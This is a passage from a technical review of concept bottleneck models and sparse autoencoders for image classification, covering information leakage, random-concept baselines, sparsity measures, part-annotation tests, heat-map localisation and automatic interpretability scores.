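Srivastava and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the original class score is $w \cdot a + b$, the activation has $n$ entries, and the concept layer consists of $K$ random directions. The best linear layer on the $K$ concept scores then reproduces the class score with an average squared error of at most

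$$\nu \left(1 - \frac{K}{n}\right) \lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{if } K < n, \qquad 0 \quad \text{if } K \geq n,$$

where $\nu$ is the variance of the activations along the direction in which they vary most. Each added concept lowers this bound by the same amount, until it reaches zero when there are as many concepts as entries in the activation.

Existing models can have more concepts than their backbone's activation has entries. The label-free ImageNet model of Oikarinen and colleagues has 4,505 concepts, while its backbone's activation has 2,048 entries. Unless a large share of the concept directions are redundant, a final layer that could use all of them freely could match the original network, and 4,505 random directions could work equally well. The model's actual final layer is sparse, which prevents it from doing this.

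A similar argument applies to sparse autoencoders, which learn to preserve the activation. If an SAE reconstructs $a$ well, then

$$w \cdot a \approx \sum_k z_k\,(w \cdot d_k) + w \cdot b_{\text{pre}},$$

so a linear layer that gives latent $k$ the weight $w \cdot d_k$ nearly reproduces the original class score. DN-CBM's accuracy on ImageNet, within a percentage point of that of a linear classifier on CLIP's activations, is therefore mainly evidence that its SAE preserves information. Shuffling the names of the latents would leave that accuracy exactly the same.

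Far fewer than $n$ concepts may be enough, because activations don't fill the whole space. According to the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a random projection into $K$ dimensions nearly preserves all distances between a finite set of points if $K$ is large enough, and the required $K$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. Pictures with similar activations therefore get similar random scores, and a classifier can still separate the classes. Schmalwasser and colleagues use a later version of the lemma that covers smooth, possibly curved surfaces. If the activations lie on a surface with $s$ dimensions, the required $K$ grows in proportion to $s$ but only with the logarithm of $n$. Earlier studies suggest that the activations of real networks lie near such surfaces, with $s$ much smaller than $n$, though Schmalwasser and colleagues allow for exceptions.

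They also construct a final classifier that recovers the activation exactly and ignores what the concepts mean. The construction rests on three assumptions:

1. The activations lie in a flat subspace with $s$ dimensions, so $a = Uz$ for a fixed matrix $U$ and a vector $z$ of $s$ numbers.
2. The original classifier is linear, apart from a softmax at the end.
3. The concept scores are $c = \sigma(Pa)$, where $P$ is a random matrix with at least $s$ rows and $\sigma$ is a function that the classifier can undo, such as tanh.

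The classifier first undoes $\sigma$ to obtain $Pa$, which equals $PUz$. Because $P$ is random and has at least $s$ rows, these equations almost certainly have a single solution,

$$z = (PU)^{\dagger}\, \sigma^{-1}(c), \qquad a = Uz,$$

where the pseudoinverse $\dagger$ solves for $z$. The classifier then applies the original network's last layer to $a$, and every prediction is identical to the original one.

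Real activations satisfy the first assumption only approximately. The third assumption holds for the raw scores of a post-hoc CBM. Every step before the softmax is then linear, so an ordinary final layer could do the whole calculation. The third assumption fails for hard concepts because rounding is irreversible. The construction shows only that such a classifier exists, and only experiments can show whether trained models come close to it.

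### Random directions and random words

To test the theory, Schmalwasser and colleagues placed frozen random directions on top of CLIP's image encoder and trained only the final layer to classify CIFAR-100. As they added directions, accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck. A linear decoder also reconstructed the activations more accurately, as the theory predicts. Post-hoc, label-free and VLG-CBMs with real concepts did only marginally better than the same number of random directions. The results were similar on CUB, CIFAR-10 and Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes.

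The real concepts in this experiment may still have been meaningful, but accuracy could not show it. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore also examine the concept layer itself, including what happens when its training images come from another dataset or a machine supplies its labels. Even accurate concept predictions do not rule out leakage. On Elements, one concept layer predicted every concept correctly, but the final layer still used leaked information.

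De Santis and colleagues replaced every concept name in VLG-CBM's list for CUB with the word "bird" and a random dictionary word, as in "bird pizza", and otherwise built the model as usual. With only one or two concepts per prediction, the model came close to the original network's accuracy of 76.7%, as it did with real concepts.

This happens because VLG-CBM looks for each phrase only in images of the classes that list it. If "bird pizza" is listed only for the great grey shrike, only images of that class can receive the label, and a unit trained on it becomes a shrike detector. The leakage formula would not detect this if these labels were used as the true concept values, because the labels identify the class.

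When De Santis and colleagues had the detector search every image for every phrase, accuracy dropped substantially for both real and random phrases. Real phrases then gave slightly higher accuracy than random ones when few concepts contributed to each prediction. Random words gave about the same accuracy in M-CBM as in this modified VLG-CBM. M-CBM's real concepts gave higher accuracy than random words when about three to five concepts accounted for most of a class score, but the difference largely disappeared at ten or more. High accuracy is therefore stronger evidence that concepts are meaningful when each decision depends on only a few of them.

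The random words still did much better than chance, probably because a detector's response to a meaningless phrase depends on the image. If the detector tends to draw a box for "bird pizza" when the bird is round and yellowish, the final layer receives a useful feature with a meaningless name.

### Counting the concepts behind a decision

Recovering the activation from random concepts generally takes many of them at once, so a sparse final layer makes it harder. Srivastava and colleagues measure sparsity by the Number of Effective Concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class:

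$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{r=1}^{C} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\{w_{rj} \neq 0\},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $w_{rj}$ is the weight of concept $j$ for class $r$. They recommend comparing CBMs at the same NEC, and added a baseline with random directions. At an NEC of 5, the accuracies were:

| Dataset and backbone | Random directions | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
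| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

In most rows, the limit makes random concepts much less accurate than real ones. In the last row, however, random directions score 15 percentage points higher than the label-free CBM and only 7 lower than VLG-CBM. That backbone had already learned to separate the bird species, so measurements along almost any five directions probably narrow down the species considerably. VLG-CBM's lead could also come from its class-dependent labels rather than from better concepts.

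NEC has a drawback when there are few classes. With the three classes in De Santis and colleagues' example, an NEC of 5 limits the entire model to 15 concepts, even if the images within each class vary a great deal. De Santis and colleagues therefore use the Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC), which measures sparsity for individual decisions. For image $i$, class $r$ and concept $j$, the size of the contribution is

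$$u_{rj}^{(i)} = \left| w_{rj}\, \ell_j^{(i)} \right|,$$

where $\ell_j^{(i)}$ is the concept's standardised logit. NCC is the average number of concepts needed to reach a share $\tau$ of the total, which is 95% for M-CBM.

Suppose five concepts contribute 6, 2, 1, 0.6 and 0.4 to a class score, for a total of 10. If $\tau$ is 95%, the largest contributions have to add up to at least 9.5. The first three add up to 9 and the first four to 9.6, so NCC counts four concepts for this decision. NEC counts all five, and NCC gives the same result as NEC if $\tau$ is 100%.

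The choice of measure matters most for skin lesions. On ISIC 2018, which has seven classes, M-CBM used 29 concepts in total and reached 69.4% accuracy at an NEC of 5. At an NCC of 5, it used 47 concepts and reached 72.8%. On ImageNet, the difference in accuracy was only about one percentage point.

### Why short explanations can still leak

Neither NEC nor NCC measures how much information each concept score contains. In the example with four birds, a linear final layer can classify every species correctly from the "yellow belly" score alone:

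| Species | Score | Weight | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow warbler | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.81 |
| Wilson's warbler | 0.7 | 1.4 | −0.49 |
| Northern cardinal | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.09 |
| American crow | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.01 |

For a Wilson's warbler, the class scores are 0.45, 0.49, 0.33 and 0.13 in the order of the table, so the model correctly picks Wilson's warbler with the highest score, 0.49. All concept and class predictions are correct, and both NEC and NCC are 1, their lowest useful value. Yet the explanation for every decision is whether the bird has a yellow belly, which does not distinguish the two warblers.

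The problem appears when a user corrects a concept score. If the user confirms that the Wilson's warbler has a yellow belly by setting the score to 1, the class scores become 0.99, 0.91, 0.51 and 0.19. The model then predicts a yellow warbler, although its prediction before the correction was right.

De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that controlling NCC does not eliminate leakage, and suggest that more bottleneck layers might make it harder for information to leak. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would remove the leakage in this example. But the model could then only distinguish warblers from the other two birds, and would identify the species correctly half the time.

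### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) starts from this loss of accuracy. Most real concept lists are incomplete, meaning that the image contains information about the class that even perfect knowledge of the concepts would not provide. In symbols, $I(Y; X \mid C) > 0$, where $X$ is the image, $Y$ the class and $C$ the true concepts. A model without leakage cannot use that information. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary if people won't accept the resulting loss of accuracy.

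The paper's proposal is to control leakage by separating the part of a concept's representation that changes when a user corrects the concept from a residual $R$, which holds everything else. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** the residual contains the information about the class that the concepts miss, so $I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$.
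- **Localisation:** the part that a correction changes adds as much information about the class as the true concept would, given the rest of the representation.

To encourage both localisation and sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second classification loss to training, calculated after replacing all the concept scores with their true values. Minimising this loss provably achieves sufficiency if localisation already holds and the final classifier is flexible enough. That networks tend to learn localisation, because it is the simplest solution, is only a hypothesis.

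The main experiment uses CUB with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. An independently trained CBM with these concepts classified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A hybrid model with 500 additional unlabelled units reached 73.3%. It predicted the concepts almost as well, ranking a random picture with a concept above one without it 93.7% of the time, compared with 93.9% for the independent model. Correcting the hybrid model's concepts also improved its accuracy. Without the extra loss, corrections had little effect on large hybrid models.

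The hybrid also seemed to weigh the concepts much as the independent model did. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights for each species. Two independent models with different random seeds shared 4.5, while a hybrid trained without the extra loss shared only 2.0 with the independent model.

These results refute the claim that leakage always makes a model unresponsive to corrections. They are weaker evidence that the named concepts explain the hybrid's decisions. The hybrid's extra accuracy isn't evidence that the concepts are meaningful, since its 500 unlabelled units could provide it even if the other 22 were meaningless. Comparing the five largest weights also ignores the combined effect of hundreds of smaller ones. The hybrid must correctly classify at least a quarter of the photographs that the independent model gets wrong, and the unlabelled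 units presumably account for many of those correct predictions. CUB's species-wide labels also make the response to corrections hard to interpret.

Espinosa Zarlenga answers such doubts by arguing that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage offers nothing better when the concept list is incomplete. Whether it offers something better depends on what the explanation is for. A model whose only concept is a yellow belly cannot explain why a bird is a Wilson's warbler, but its concept score fully accounts for its prediction. The hybrid's concept scores account for only part of its prediction. A doctor who mainly needs the right diagnosis might reasonably prefer the hybrid, while someone checking what the classifier relies on would have more use for the model without leakage.

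The defence also doesn't cover the leakage in the random-word experiments. A hybrid model keeps its extra information in separate units, so a user could see how much those units contribute to each class score. The "bird pizza" score and the leaky "yellow belly" score each combine the extra information and the concept in a single number, so correcting that number overwrites both. The extra loss also requires true concept labels, so label-free models can't use it directly, even though Espinosa Zarlenga considers the case for benign leakage strongest for those models.

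*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts leakage from the class as useful when the concepts are incomplete and the leakage is well controlled, but treats leakage between concepts as always undesirable. It may be difficult to allow the first kind while avoiding the second. In their news classifier, Moreau and colleagues found that concepts with more of one kind also tended to have more of the other.

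## Tests against annotated parts and attributes

Some datasets have labels for the parts and attributes in their images, so researchers can check concept scores against those labels. Alshami and colleagues did this for six concept bottleneck models, using the same type of backbone for all six and training each with three random seeds. Three of the models are hard: the autoregressive CBM and two versions of the stochastic CBM, one with a separate covariance matrix for each image and one with a shared matrix. The other three are soft: the standard CBM, the concept embedding model, and the minimal CBM, which adds random noise to the concept values during training.

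The tests used CUB and two datasets with outlined parts, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. PartImageNet has 24,067 pictures in 158 classes, with 40 concepts such as "snake head" and "car body". The tests used only the 4,737 Pascal-Part pictures that show a single object, which have 20 classes and 89 concepts. In both part datasets, a concept is the presence of a part.

### Accurate concepts, inaccurate classes

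Each cell gives the class accuracy followed by the concept accuracy.

| Model | CUB | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive (hard) | 72% / 96% | 9% / 98% | 58% / 97% |
| Stochastic, separate matrices (hard) | 73% / 96% | 10% / 98% | 70% / 96% |
| Stochastic, shared matrix (hard) | 73% / 96% | 10% / 98% | 52% / 96% |
| Standard (soft) | 70% / 95% | 71% / 99% | 80% / 96% |
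| Concept embedding (soft) | 73% / 96% | 75% / 98% | 81% / 96% |
| Minimal (soft) | 74% / 72% | 72% / 98% | 83% / 77% |
| Ordinary network | 73% | 77% | 89% |

On PartImageNet, the hard models predict 98% of the concepts correctly but at most 10% of the classes. The low class accuracy comes from the concept list, whose 40 parts belong to 11 broad groups, such as snakes, cars and birds. Even perfect part labels can barely distinguish one snake species from another. A classifier given only the group could get about 11 of the 158 classes right, or 7%. Information about which parts are visible helps a little more, and a classifier that Alshami and colleagues trained on the true part labels reached about 12%.

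The concept accuracies are also less impressive than they look. According to Alshami and colleagues' part counts, an average training picture in PartImageNet contains about three of the 40 parts, so a model that always predicted "absent" would be right about 92% of the time. On Pascal-Part, it would be right about 91% of the time. The minimal CBM's concept accuracy is well below that, at 77%, yet it has the highest class accuracy of the six.

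The soft models reach 71% to 75% on PartImageNet with the same 40 concepts. The yes-or-no labels contain too little information for that accuracy, so most of it must come from leakage.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* describes a direct test of this on knee X-rays with single-concept models. A classifier given the true value of the concept predicted the arthritis grade with an error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. Their single score must have contained much more information about the grade than the concept it was named after did. With sequential training, where the grade doesn't influence the concept scores, the errors were 0.56 to 0.76.

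### Purity, completeness and the price of hard concepts

Purity measures whether each annotated concept corresponds to one concept score and no other. Alshami and colleagues first calculate the agreement between every true concept $c_i$ and every score $\hat{c}_j$,

$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + H(c_i \mid \hat{c}_j) + H(\hat{c}_j \mid c_i)},$$

where $H(c_i \mid \hat{c}_j)$ is the uncertainty about the concept that remains once somebody knows the score, and $H(\hat{c}_j \mid c_i)$ is the reverse. Purity is the gap between the highest and second-highest agreement for a true concept, averaged over all concepts.

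The leaky "yellow belly" score had a different value for each of four birds, so it determines whether the belly is yellow. Knowing the belly's colour still leaves one bit of uncertainty about the score, so the agreement is $1/(1+0+1) = 0.5$. Rounding the score to 0 or 1 raises the agreement to 1. If the next-best score has an agreement of 0.4, the purity for this concept is 0.1 before rounding and 0.6 after.

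The hard models had higher purity than the soft ones on all three datasets, and almost no leakage. Purity was lower on the two part datasets for every type of model, which Alshami and colleagues attribute to the annotations. For example, "snake head" occurs in 2,312 training pictures and "snake body" in 2,360, presumably mostly the same ones. Perfect scores for the two parts would be almost interchangeable, so their purity would be close to zero. Purity can therefore be low because the concepts overlap in the data, even if the model has not confused them.

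Output completeness tests how many concepts a model needs for its predictions. For each class, Alshami and colleagues rank the concepts by how much the correct class's score changes, on average, when they set the concept to zero. They delete concepts in that order and measure the average class accuracy as they go. For insertion, they start with every concept at zero and restore them in the same order. A model that relies on a few concepts should have low average accuracy during deletion and high average accuracy during insertion.

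On CUB, the average accuracy during deletion was 7% to 9% for the hard models, 10% for the standard CBM, 11% for the minimal CBM and 47% for the concept embedding model. Alshami and colleagues conclude that hard models rely more sharply on a small set of concepts, but the results on the part datasets don't support this. On PartImageNet, the hard models averaged only 1%, but they started at 10% or less. The standard CBM kept about the same share of its starting accuracy, averaging 6% after starting at 71%. On Pascal-Part, the standard CBM lost a larger share of its accuracy than any hard model did. Only the concept embedding model, which spreads its evidence over many concepts, clearly differs from the others on every dataset.

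The insertion results are harder to interpret. The standard CBM averaged 74.2% on CUB while concepts were still missing, but reached only 70% once all were inserted. This can happen because the insertion order depends on the correct class, so the procedure leaks information about that class to the model.

Hard models were about as accurate as the ordinary network on CUB, but their accuracy was 19 to 37 percentage points lower on Pascal-Part, and they lost nearly all of it on PartImageNet. Alshami and colleagues also combine leakage, purity and localisation into a single "intervention risk", which is lower for hard models. This score is a rule of thumb and does not measure what happens when somebody corrects a concept, but the result agrees with Park's finding that hard CBMs responded better to corrections than concept embedding models. Whether to use hard concepts matters most when the concept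 list is incomplete.

### One list of attributes per species

CUB looks like the easy case partly because of how researchers prepare its labels. Koh and colleagues introduced a majority vote that gives every photograph of a species the same 112 concept labels. A model that always recognised the species could therefore reach 100% concept accuracy by reproducing that species' labels, even if its predictions about the belly or wings didn't depend on those parts of the image.

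*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared these lists with the original labels for individual photographs. The two agreed on about 82% of the combinations of image and concept. Keeping only the labels that workers had marked as definite raised agreement to just 84%. Hidden body parts explain some of the disagreement, but in almost two thirds of the conflicts the worker had seen a concept that the species list marks as absent, such as a female's plumage.

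CBMs reach a concept accuracy of about 95% on CUB. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model that predicted attributes only from what each photograph shows would agree with the attribute lists for each species just 82% of the time, so accuracy well above that must come from recognising the species. The limit is less strict than this suggests, because some of the disagreement comes from careless workers' mistakes, which an accurate model would not repeat. But when Saralajew and colleagues scored a standard CBM trained on the species lists against the labels for individual photographs, its concept accuracy dropped from 95% to 81%, almost the same as if it had output the list for each species.

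Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify the species from the workers' labels for each photograph. The best one was right 37.5% of the time, about half the accuracy of most CBMs on CUB. They treat this figure as a reference point and not a ceiling, since the labels are noisy and omit details that a photograph shows, such as how yellow a belly is. For the concept embedding model, they traced part of the difference to information in the vectors behind the concept scores, which a user reading the explanation does not see. When they trained the model on the species lists, it classified 76.9% of the birds correctly, while a linear classifier given only its concept scores was right for 69.7%. When they trained it on the labels for individual photographs, the figures were 67.5% and 52.2%.

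The species lists also weaken the leakage test, because the "true" labels together already identify the species. A hard model that reproduces the list therefore shows no leakage. Saralajew and colleagues similarly point out that rounding the scores does not remove class information when the rounded list itself identifies the species.

### Does the model look at the right part?

A model's prediction of "wing pattern" should depend on the part of the image that shows the wing. In 2021, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* presented heat maps in which the region highlighted for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and the region for "leg colour" missed the leg. These were only a few examples, and the paper raises the possibility that heat maps are poorly suited to the task.

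Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how often a concept's heat map points to the right body part. They cropped each photograph to the bird, drew a box of 90 by 90 pixels around the heat map's peak, and checked whether the box contained the part. For standard CBMs with eight different backbones, the box contained the right part 11.7% to 26.2% of the time. At the usual picture size of 224 by 224 pixels, the box covers 16% of the picture, so some of these results are no better than would be expected from placing the box at random.

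Huang and colleagues also built a CBM that compares small regions of an image with learned examples of parts. With the ResNet-18 backbone, it found the right part 62.8% of the time, compared with 22.6% for the standard CBM, and was slightly more accurate at naming the species. A CBM therefore does not have to localise poorly to be accurate. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the new model supplies its own heat maps, while the others needed a separate method to produce them. However, blacking out the relevant part significantly reduced the new model's concept accuracy, which supports the result without relying on heat maps.

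*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) also hides parts, in one of its three tests of whether a concept score depends on the right region. On CUB, blacking out the relevant body part changed a standard CBM's concept scores by 0.113 on average, and blacking out an unrelated part changed them by 0.107. One model still predicted the colour of a tail after the tail was hidden. On COCO, where the concepts are whole objects, the difference was larger, with changes of 0.144 and 0.095 respectively.

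Raman and colleagues' tests on artificial pictures of triangles and squares suggest why CUB is so difficult. The shapes varied independently, so a model could not infer one from another. Hiding the relevant shape changed the concept score by 0.500, while hiding a different one changed it by only 0.052. Raman and colleagues also found that concept scores depended less on other concepts when the training data contained more combinations of concepts. CUB can have at most 200 combinations when each of its 200 species has a single list of concepts. Even when the shapes varied independently, deliberately optimised changes outside the relevant shape could move a deep network's concept score across almost its whole range.

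Alshami and colleagues avoid hiding parts because it can produce unnatural pictures. They use the energy pointing game (EPG), which measures how much of a concept's heat map lies inside the annotated region:

$$\text{EPG} = \frac{\text{positive attribution inside the region}}{\text{positive attribution in the whole picture}}.$$

The table gives the range over the six models for three heat map methods. The last column gives the approximate score of a heat map spread evenly over the picture, which equals the share of the picture that the annotated regions cover. This score is based on the average region sizes listed for the training pictures.

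| Dataset | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input × Gradient | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 26–40% | 53–68% | 22–29% | 12% |
| PartImageNet | 11–17% | 20–23% | 11–12% | 7% |
| Pascal-Part | 6–7% | 8–10% | 5–6% | 5% |

With Grad-CAM, the method Alshami and colleagues use for their main results, scores fall from as much as 40% on CUB to at most 17% and 7% on the two part datasets. Some of this fall is due to the annotations. The regions they list for CUB are outlines of whole birds, so a heat map for "wing colour" apparently gets the full score if it covers the head. The other two datasets outline individual parts, some of them tiny. The average left eyebrow in Pascal-Part covers 0.09% of the picture. But region size does not explain the whole fall, because the scores on Pascal-Part are also barely higher than those of an evenly spread heat map.

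The choice of heat-map method affects which model appears best. On CUB, the ranking of the six models by Grad-CAM had a correlation of −0.03 with the ranking by Input × Gradient, and on Pascal-Part the correlation was −0.37. Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM agreed better, but Guided Grad-CAM is partly computed from Grad-CAM. The scores are therefore reasonable evidence that localisation on small parts is poor in general, but not that one CBM localises better than another.

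A model can also consistently highlight the wrong region for a concept. Alshami and colleagues used DINOv2 to compare the regions a concept highlights in different pictures. Similarity, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.46 to 0.52 on CUB and 0.34 to 0.40 on Pascal-Part. They suggest that the heat maps are often too broad and may repeatedly cover the whole object instead of the part.

Saralajew and colleagues removed the need for a heat-map method by building a model in which each concept score comes from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels. The location of the evidence is then known exactly. They trained one version on the species lists and another on the labels for individual photographs, and measured how often the patch was within about 34 pixels of the right body part:

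| Concepts about the | Species lists | Individual labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

The version trained on species lists relied mostly on the head, even for concepts about the body, wings or tail. This makes sense because the head is especially useful for telling species apart, and training on the lists rewards the use of any cue to the species. Labels for individual photographs reduced the problem, but it persisted, especially for legs and tails. The test covers only concepts that the model correctly predicted as present, so it does not show where false alarms come from.

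Restricting the model to patches also made its concept scores less informative about species. With the species lists, a linear classifier identified 43% of the birds from these scores, compared with 72% from the scores of a similar model that could use the whole picture. Concept accuracy fell much less, from 95.8% to 90.4%. Saralajew and colleagues caution that the two models differ in more than the size of the region they can see, but the comparison suggests that much of the extra information about species comes from outside the part that a concept describes.

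They also blurred body parts to see whether the concept scores responded. In the concept embedding model, blurring the relevant part lowered a concept's probability by only 0.034 on average, compared with 0.017 for a random region. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of the cases, and a user comparing the concept scores before and after would see almost no reason for the change.

Even a perfect localisation score doesn't show which property of the part the model uses. A heat map that covers exactly the belly fits "yellow belly" and "striped belly" equally well. Part annotations also can't test concepts without a location, so Saralajew and colleagues had to leave out a bird's size, overall shape and main colour.

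## Automatic scores and human judgement

Without concept labels, researchers judge discovered concepts with automatic scores or by asking people. These tests measure different things, such as whether a concept is coherent, whether its name is accurate, and whether it helps people understand the classifier. A concept is coherent if the images that activate it share something a person can recognise. For example, a latent for tangled branches can be coherent even if it is named "bird".

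### Do the images resemble each other?

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measure coherence with the Monosemanticity Score. A separate vision model, usually DINOv2, turns every image into a vector, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between images $n$ and $m$. The latent's activations, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are $\tilde{a}_n$. For $N$ images, the score is

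$$\text{MS} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{n \neq m} \tilde{a}_n\, \tilde{a}_m\, s_{nm},$$

so a pair of images counts most when both strongly activate the latent.

Pach and colleagues describe this as a weighted average, but the printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. The difference is large for sparse latents. Suppose a latent has activations of 1 and 0.8 on two woodpeckers, 0.5 on a birch trunk and 0 on a car. The woodpeckers have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.3 to the trunk. The weighted similarities add up to $0.72 + 0.15 + 0.12 = 0.99$. Dividing by the total weight, 1.7, gives 0.58, while dividing by the six pairs gives 0.17. Adding 96 pictures on which the latent is zero leaves the first result at 0.58 but lowers the second to 0.0002. The paper reports scores of up to 1.00, which a sparse latent could not reach with the printed formula, so the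 researchers presumably divided by the total weight.

In the CLIP layers tested, the best original unit scored 0.01. The best latent of a BatchTopK SAE scored between 0.57 and 0.73 even when the SAE had no more latents than the layer had units, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. These are only the highest scores, and a larger SAE has more chances to include a latent that responds to a few nearly identical pictures.

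To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues put 1,000 questions to 71 online workers and collected three answers per question. Each question showed two sets of images and asked which was more focused on a single thing. The majority answer matched the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was only 55.7% when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1, but rose to 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The score therefore detects large differences in coherence well but is nearly useless for small ones.

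A score based on overall similarity may also underrate abstract concepts. In the DN-CBM paper, Rao and colleagues show a latent named "asleep" that responds to sleeping animals of various species. People easily see what these pictures have in common, but the score could be low because the animals look so different.

### Can a description predict the activations?

Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the autointerpretability score from research on language models. The idea is that a good description of a latent should let somebody predict where it will activate:

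1. Train an SAE on patch activations. Discard rarely active latents and keep the 200 with the highest average activation.
2. Divide each image into 16 squares and have the vision-language model LLaVA describe the textures, shapes and colours in each.
3. For each latent, take the ten images that activate it most. Give the language model Gemma the captions from five of them, together with the latent's activation on each square, and ask what causes high activation.
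4. Give Gemma its own description and the captions from the other five images and five random ones. Ask it to predict the activation on every square.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and true activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means that the description was no help.

The scores depend on the content of the captions, since shuffling the captions lowered the average score for one SAE on CUB from 0.35 to −0.01. But captioning discards visual detail, so a latent can get a low score because LLaVA's caption omits what the latent responds to.

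A high score doesn't guarantee a complete description either. Gemma described one latent as responding to green vegetation, and this description scored 0.76. But one of the squares Gemma had seen was a patch of blue sky with an activation of 6 out of 10, the same as for a curled leaf. The latent evidently responds to something broader than vegetation, but the description was good enough to predict most activations.

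Chiaburu and colleagues used 5,794 pictures from CUB, 100 classes of ImageNet with about 200 pictures each (ImageNet100), and 4,572 pictures from Caltech 101, a set of pictures that mostly show single objects. They trained three kinds of SAE on three backbones: DINOv2, an ordinary vision transformer (ViT) and SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. Averaged over the backbones, the autointerpretability scores were:

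| SAE | Latents active per patch | CUB | ImageNet100 | Caltech 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 50% | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

No dataset was easiest for every SAE. Matching pursuit did best on ImageNet100 with all three backbones, while the L1 SAE always did worst on Caltech 101. But the Monosemanticity Score was highest on CUB in all nine combinations of SAE and backbone. This probably reflects the dataset more than the latents, because all CUB pictures show birds, so even a latent that responded equally to every picture would get a fairly high score.

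Chiaburu and colleagues ran a small validation with people, keeping the 16 of 21 participants who gave reasonably specific descriptions. The study covered two latents from a matching-pursuit SAE trained on CUB, one for branches and one for water. Participants looked at five images with the activation marked on each square, described the concept, and then predicted the activations for ten more images. Their average scores were 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for Gemma. Over 14 images on which the latents were active, the correlation between human and Gemma scores was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

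So the images that were difficult for Gemma tended to be difficult for the participants too. But two latents, both easy to describe, are too few to show that the score ranks *latents* as people would. Excluding vague answers also removed the people who had failed to find a concept, and a test of interpretability should count those failures.

### Why the scores disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues compared seven measures across all 27 combinations of SAE, backbone and dataset. Besides the autointerpretability score and the Monosemanticity Score, they included reconstruction accuracy, the share of active latents, the largest overlap between two directions, the distance between the directions and real activations, and the share of latent pairs that are ever active together. Only three of the 21 pairs of measures had a correlation above 0.6 or below −0.6. None of the three included either score,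 and two had the opposite sign from what the researchers expected.

They conclude that no single measure of this kind can verify that an SAE is interpretable. The conclusion is reasonable, but some of the disagreement between measures may come from how they ran the comparison. Their version of the Monosemanticity Score divides by the number of pairs, which penalises sparse latents. For every backbone and dataset, the L1 SAE scored highest, followed by TopK and then matching pursuit, which is also the order of their shares of active latents. But matching pursuit had the best autointerpretability score in six of the nine cases. This division could also help explain why none of their Monosemanticity Scores exceeded 0.11, whereas Pach and colleagues found roughly 0.1 to 0.6 for SAEs of similar relative size.

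The L1 SAEs had about 6,100 of their 12,288 latents active on a typical patch and the TopK SAEs about 2,500, so only the matching-pursuit SAEs were usefully sparse. The L1 SAEs may hardly have learned a dictionary. The largest overlap between two of their directions was 0.3146 for DINOv2 and 0.2111 for the other two backbones, and each value was the same to four decimal places on all three datasets. The most likely explanation is that training left the directions close to a shared random initialization. If so, their respectable autointerpretability scores are another example of a measure that does not separate trained dictionaries from untrained ones.

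The two scores even differ on whether an SAE helps. On CUB, the L1 SAE's latents had a higher autointerpretability score than the units in DINOv2's final layer (0.35 compared with 0.28) but a lower Monosemanticity Score (0.050 compared with 0.060). The denominator may again be responsible, since DINOv2's units are not sparse.

### Language and images give opposite answers

Alshami and colleagues found a similar conflict when they tested five models that need no concept labels. Three use SAEs: DN-CBM, CFM and the Matryoshka SAE of Zaigrajew and colleagues. The other two are SALF-CBM, which uses CLIP to score concepts at each location in the image, and D-CBM, which groups similar image segments into concepts.

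Alshami and colleagues first compared the regions that each concept highlights, as they had for the supervised models. The similarity of these regions, which they call semantic coherence, was low for all five models, and lower on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part than on CUB. They point to the small parts in those two datasets as the reason for the drop. But this test doesn't use the part annotations, and the greater variety of the pictures could explain the drop just as well.

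Semantic coherence also weights weak and strong activations equally. On CUB, only 1,257 of DN-CBM's latents ever activated, but an average of 615 activated on each picture. A typical active latent thus responded to about half of the pictures, so the regions it highlighted could hardly all look alike. For CFM, a typical active latent responded to about 1.5% of the pictures.

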